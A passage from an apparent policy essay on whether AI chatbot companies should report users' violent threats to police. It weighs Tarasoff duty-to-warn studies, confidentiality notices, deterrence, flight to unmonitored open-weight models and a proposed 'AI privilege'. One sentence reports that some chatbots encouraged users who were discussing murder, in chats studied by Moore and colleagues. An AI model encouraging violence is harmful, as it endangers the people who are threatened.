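The closest test of whether compulsory warnings backfire comes from therapy. After *Tarasoff*, many American states required therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatened. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Edwards examined what happened to homicide in those states. An earlier version, a chapter of his dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), describes the method in detail.

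Edwards used yearly homicide rates from 1981 to 2003. States adopted their laws at different times, so he could compare the change in the homicide rate in a state that had just adopted one with the change over the same years in states that hadn't. He controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year and each state's own trend, as well as for things such as unemployment, police spending and the number of psychologists.

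He estimated that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by about 5%, or roughly four extra deaths a year for every million people. He attributed the increase to patients hiding violent thoughts or avoiding treatment, and to therapists turning away patients who might get them sued. As a result, he argued, some killings that therapy would have prevented took place.

Several of his checks support this. The estimate rose by around seven percentage points when he left out killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws matter mostly when a patient has a particular victim in mind. The laws had almost no detectable effect on manslaughter, robbery, larceny or car theft, so the estimate probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime. Results were similar for laws passed by legislatures and duties created by judges.

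The size of the estimate is harder to believe. Edwards cites a British figure that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar and the laws affected only those people, they would have had to commit about half as many homicides again to raise the total by 5%. People who avoided treatment because of the law would enlarge the group, but the effect would still be very large for a rule about when therapists must warn someone about a patient.

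Timing is another problem, because many states adopted their laws between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murders much more in some cities than in others. Edwards had no good measure of crack use for the whole period, so he used drug deaths for the earlier years and federal cocaine arrests for the later ones. The robbery result is somewhat reassuring, since crack probably increased robberies too. His estimate also fell as he developed the study. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), a blog post about his January 2010 draft, gives nearly twice the final figure.

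Economists have since become more wary of this kind of comparison. When states adopt a law in different years, a standard model partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. This can distort the result if the law's effect changes over time, and in Edwards's figures the effect appears to have grown after the first two years. Newer methods avoid the problem, but no one is known to have repeated his study with them or published a direct rebuttal.

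*The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) raises doubts about what the laws changed in practice. It describes a survey in which 76% of psychologists picked the wrong description of their own state's law. Many thought they had to warn the victim and the police even when the patient seemed unlikely to act. Patients presumably knew even less. If therapists everywhere acted as though they had a strict duty to warn, comparing states would understate the effect of warnings. But it is also hard to see how such a poorly understood difference in law could have changed so many patients' behaviour.

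Reviewers disagree about which states have a mandatory duty. Edwards counted 33 in one version of his list, while an earlier review counted 27. His count was higher mostly because he included states such as Georgia, whose courts had only indicated that they would recognise a duty in the right case.

Even if the 5% figure is right, it is a much stronger argument against requiring companies to report users than against allowing them to. Edwards found no clear effect on homicide in states that only permitted therapists to warn, and American law similarly allows chatbot companies to report users without generally requiring it. But his estimate for those states was too imprecise to show that they avoided the harm, and a company that fears lawsuits may report as readily as one that is legally required to.

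The bigger difference is that therapy is treatment, so a patient who stops going loses the help of a trained person who might have talked him out of violence. But a user may be safer if he stops discussing a murder with a chatbot that encourages him, as some chatbots did in the chats Moore and colleagues studied. The chilling argument gets stronger as chatbots get better at calming people, and companies that rely on it should be able to show that their chatbots calm people.

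### Whether people say less when they know the limits

In a 1970s survey that Edwards cites, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence after *Tarasoff*. In a later survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards admits that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, because they disliked a rule that exposed them to lawsuits. Badre and Joshi, two psychiatrists, worry that closer surveillance of troubled people could put off patients who would benefit from treatment, but this is a professional opinion and not a measurement.

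A randomised trial provides better evidence, though it concerned teenagers and doctors. In 1997 Carol Ford and her colleagues had 562 Californian high-school students listen to a recording of a medical appointment. Of those who heard no promise of confidentiality, 39% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard a promise. Of those who heard an unconditional promise, 72% said they would go back to the doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard a promise with exceptions.

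These were answers about an imaginary doctor, and real patients may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that telling people about exceptions to confidentiality puts some of them off, though most stay willing to return. A promise of confidentiality with exceptions may also work better than saying nothing, which is roughly the situation when a chatbot's only notice is in its privacy policy.

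Whether a therapist talks to the patient before reporting a threat also seems to matter. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists who first told the patient they might have to report a threat said the report either helped the relationship or made no difference. Those who hadn't discussed it beforehand said the relationship suffered. The therapists were judging their own work, and presumably found it easier to talk things over with calmer patients. But talking first also makes sense because the therapist may learn that the patient doesn't mean the threat.

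Claude or ChatGPT could do something similar. Besides asking a user whether he means a threat, it could tell him plainly that employees may read the conversation and contact the police if someone is in danger. A notice at that point would reach the few people it concerns without making other users nervous about asking ordinary questions. But it would also alert a real attacker, so a company might want to leave it out when a threat already looks specific and urgent.

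### Deterrence, and users who go elsewhere

It would be good if fear of being reported stopped some messages, such as bomb threats people type at Claude to let off steam, or a man's question to ChatGPT about how to find his former girlfriend. But a company can't report a plan that a user is too afraid to write down. The Palm Beach County case began because a man wrote down his plan, and if publicity about reporting had taught him to keep it to himself, the police might never have checked on the woman.

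So far, publicity doesn't seem to have stopped everyone from writing such messages. The Lee County woman typed hers six weeks after the Palm Beach County man pleaded guilty in the same state, and the man in Namyangju made his threat two months after her arrest. They may never have heard about the earlier cases. ChatGPT's audience also grew by about a third between February and early December 2026, which included the outcry over Tumbler Ridge and both Florida arrests. People have kept writing on other monitored services too, including the many students whom Gaggle flagged on their school accounts. This is evidence against a general move away from chatbots, but it can't show whether a small number of users have stopped raising particular subjects.

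Users who want to leave a chatbot that might report them have alternatives. DuckDuckGo advertises free, anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If that works as promised, a company that spotted a threat might not know who had typed it. People can also download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on their own computer. No company then sees the conversation, so nobody can report it to police, ban the user or direct them to a crisis line.

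There is little sign that ordinary users want unmonitored chatbots enough to seek them out. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, the option to keep all processing on their own device did less to make participants willing to confide than a delete button did, and they had trouble understanding how it worked. Interest in Tor after the Snowden disclosures was short-lived. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooter returned to ChatGPT after her ban instead of finding an unmonitored chatbot.

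Surveys of ordinary users are a poor guide to whether people who are really planning violence will move to private models. Such people are so rare that a few hundred could move without noticeably changing any usage figure. They have the strongest reason to move, and each well-publicised arrest reminds them of it. If they left, harmless users would make up an even larger share of the people companies report.

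### A legal privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman's suggestion that talking to ChatGPT should be as private as talking to a doctor or lawyer has led to discussion of an "AI privilege". A privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain conversations out of court. It differs from a duty of confidentiality, which stops the listener from telling other people. A privilege alone would not stop OpenAI from calling the police, although it might stop prosecutors from using the messages at trial.

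Even the confidentiality rules that Altman had in mind have exceptions for danger. Connecticut's law, which Edwards quotes, lets psychologists disclose what a patient said if they believe in good faith that there is a "risk of imminent personal injury" to the patient or someone else. Florida has a similar exception. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. A law that treated ChatGPT like a therapist or lawyer would very likely allow OpenAI to report a credible threat to kill someone, and an exception like Connecticut's would also allow a report about a suicidal user.

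A privilege could still change what happens after a report. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker had told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor, and one of them warned her. The government charged him with making threats. The Sixth Circuit held that the therapists' duty to protect the supervisor didn't let prosecutors call them to testify against him. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2003, though another federal appeals court had been willing to allow such testimony.

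Applied to chatbots, the *Hayes* approach would let Anthropic warn a sheriff's office but prevent the state from convicting a user for what she typed to Claude. Police could still visit her, look for a gun and charge her with anything else they found. Users would have less reason to fear confiding in Claude, and the approach would suit people who want referrals to prevent violence without making private outbursts felonies. But it would make prosecutions like the one in Lee County almost impossible, which supporters of earlier reporting might not accept.

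A legal privilege for chatbot conversations would also be difficult to write. Courts protect conversations with a therapist partly because they are confidential and partly because they serve treatment. ChatGPT's users ask about subjects as different as tax, homework and murder, and OpenAI's employees may read what they write. Congress or a state legislature would have to decide which conversations to protect, and whether a company could still train its models on conversations that a court wasn't allowed to see.

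Some proposals would protect conversations by changing the product. IAPP's *new study maps the privacy gap in consumer ai* describes a comparison of how the makers of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, reuse chats and have people review them. The researchers found the policies more opaque than abusive, and proposed a "Sealed Mode" for consumers. If this mode kept out safety reviewers as well as advertisers, it would prevent referrals far more effectively than a privilege would, because the company would have nothing to report. But users with violent thoughts would have much the same reason to keep quiet as they do now if safety reviewers could still read their chats.
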